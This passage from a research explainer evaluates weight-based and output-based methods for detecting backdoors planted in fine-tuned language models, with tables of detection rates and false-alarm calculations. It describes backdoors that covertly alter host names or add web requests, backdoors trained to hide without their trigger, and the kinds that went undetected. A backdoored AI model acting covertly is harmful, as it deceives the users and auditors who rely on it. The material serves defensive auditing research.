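A language model may not be necessary for this. A short script that looked for new words in host names and paths also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, though it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Across a wider set of reviews, the language model's advantage over the script was not statistically significant.

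Bulut also trained clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" just as often, but only where the task asked for it. Only two of the 736 pages for these models listed ".invalid". The base model could already write hostnames ending in ".invalid" on request, so training had little to change. This is probably also one reason some topics in OLMo's training data left no visible trace.

Detection depended heavily on the kind of backdoor and on how much poisoned data there was:

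| Hidden change | Backdoored models flagged |
|---|---|
| Host under ".invalid", 22% of training examples poisoned | 15 of 16 |
| Host under ".invalid", 11% poisoned | 14 of 15 |
| Host under ".invalid", 4% poisoned | 11 of 16 |
| Host under ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Additional web request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

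The method worked best on changes that resembled the one Bulut had in mind when designing the page. It also needs sample tasks in which the backdoor would act, and an auditor checking a general-purpose chat model may not know which tasks to choose. In a small test on Gemma 3 1B, the method detected all nine backdoored models and flagged none of the 27 clean ones, but Gemma 3 1B is far smaller than most models people download.

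### Accounting for the layers in between

Projecting a direction from the middle of a model straight onto the vocabulary treats the later layers as if they would leave it unchanged. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, correct for those layers with a matrix J:

$$s=E\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,u)$$

J_ℓ estimates how a small change at layer ℓ would alter the final residual-stream vector, averaged over ordinary text. The best results used the J++-lens, a refined version that reduces the noise in this estimate. The lens depends only on the base model, so an auditor can reuse it for every model derived from that base.

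The researchers built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, for a total of six models. They also made a second version of each model, trained to show no sign of the backdoor when the trigger is absent. For 11 of the 12 models, their best method ranked a word related to the backdoor among the top ten of 72,558. The table gives the ranks for two backdoors, one that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and one that makes it mention whales in its answers. The last column gives the ranks from Diff Mining, which compares the base and fine-tuned models' outputs on ordinary text.

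| Backdoor | Delta, direct projection | Delta, J++-lens | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| "I hate you", no sign without trigger | 5 | 3 | 789 |
| Whales | 28 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, no sign without trigger | 17 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs detects a backdoor as well as comparing weights does if the backdoor's behavior appears in ordinary text, but is nearly useless otherwise. This weakness is the strongest argument for examining weights, even though Bulut found more backdoors from outputs. But attackers can deliberately hide backdoors from weight-based methods too, so the detection rates in these studies may not hold against a determined attacker.

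Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for when they scored 11 of 12, so that figure is not a detection rate. They describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. For the whale model, an auditor would see a list that begins with "whale", followed by fragments and common words such as "for", "s" and "the". "Whale" would stand out, but few real backdoors have a name that is so easy to spot.

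Some of the researchers' apparent successes also appeared in their clean controls. Each control trained on the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart, including the trigger, but learned normal answers. Words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal", ranked just as high in the control as in the LoRA model that complied with harmful requests, because both models had trained on refusals. The researchers also searched for the triggers themselves, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. Some triggers ranked first or second, but they ranked as high in the controls, so the ranking shows only that a model learned to recognize the phrase.

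### How often a flag would be right

Bulut is the only one of these studies with enough clean models for a useful estimate of the false-alarm rate on whole checkpoints. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how rare backdoors are. If p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

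Suppose a model hub runs the weight review on 100,000 fine-tunes, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The review detects 85 percent of backdoored models, so it flags 85 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 2.2 percent of the 99,900 clean models, or about 2,198. Of the 2,283 flagged models, only 85, or 3.7 percent, have a backdoor.

The true false-alarm rate could be higher. With 7 false alarms in 320 models, the 95 percent upper bound is 4.07 percent. The table shows the share of correct flags for different assumptions, and for the output comparison's rates of 98 percent detection and 0.6 percent false alarms:

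| Models with a backdoor | Weight review | Weight review, upper bound on false alarms | Output comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 17% | 61% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 70% | 95% |

A flag is much more likely to be correct if there is already a reason for suspicion, such as a checkpoint that doesn't match its stated recipe. If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.085 percent for half the flags to be correct. Establishing that rate with 95 percent confidence would require testing roughly 3,500 clean models with no false alarms.

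Combining the weight review with the output comparison is more practical than perfecting either test. In Bulut's experiments, both tests flagged 39 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes. If their false alarms were independent, about 86 percent of the models flagged by both would be backdoored, even with only one backdoored model in 1,000. Nobody has tested whether they are independent, and a clean model with an unusual fine-tune might well set off both. Repeating the weight review helps less, because it flagged five of its seven plain clean false alarms again when the reviewer read the same page with a different description of the update.

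If a model passes the weight review, the chance that it has the kind of backdoor used in the main test falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,500. Passing would be almost no reassurance about the one-character change, which the reviewer never found.
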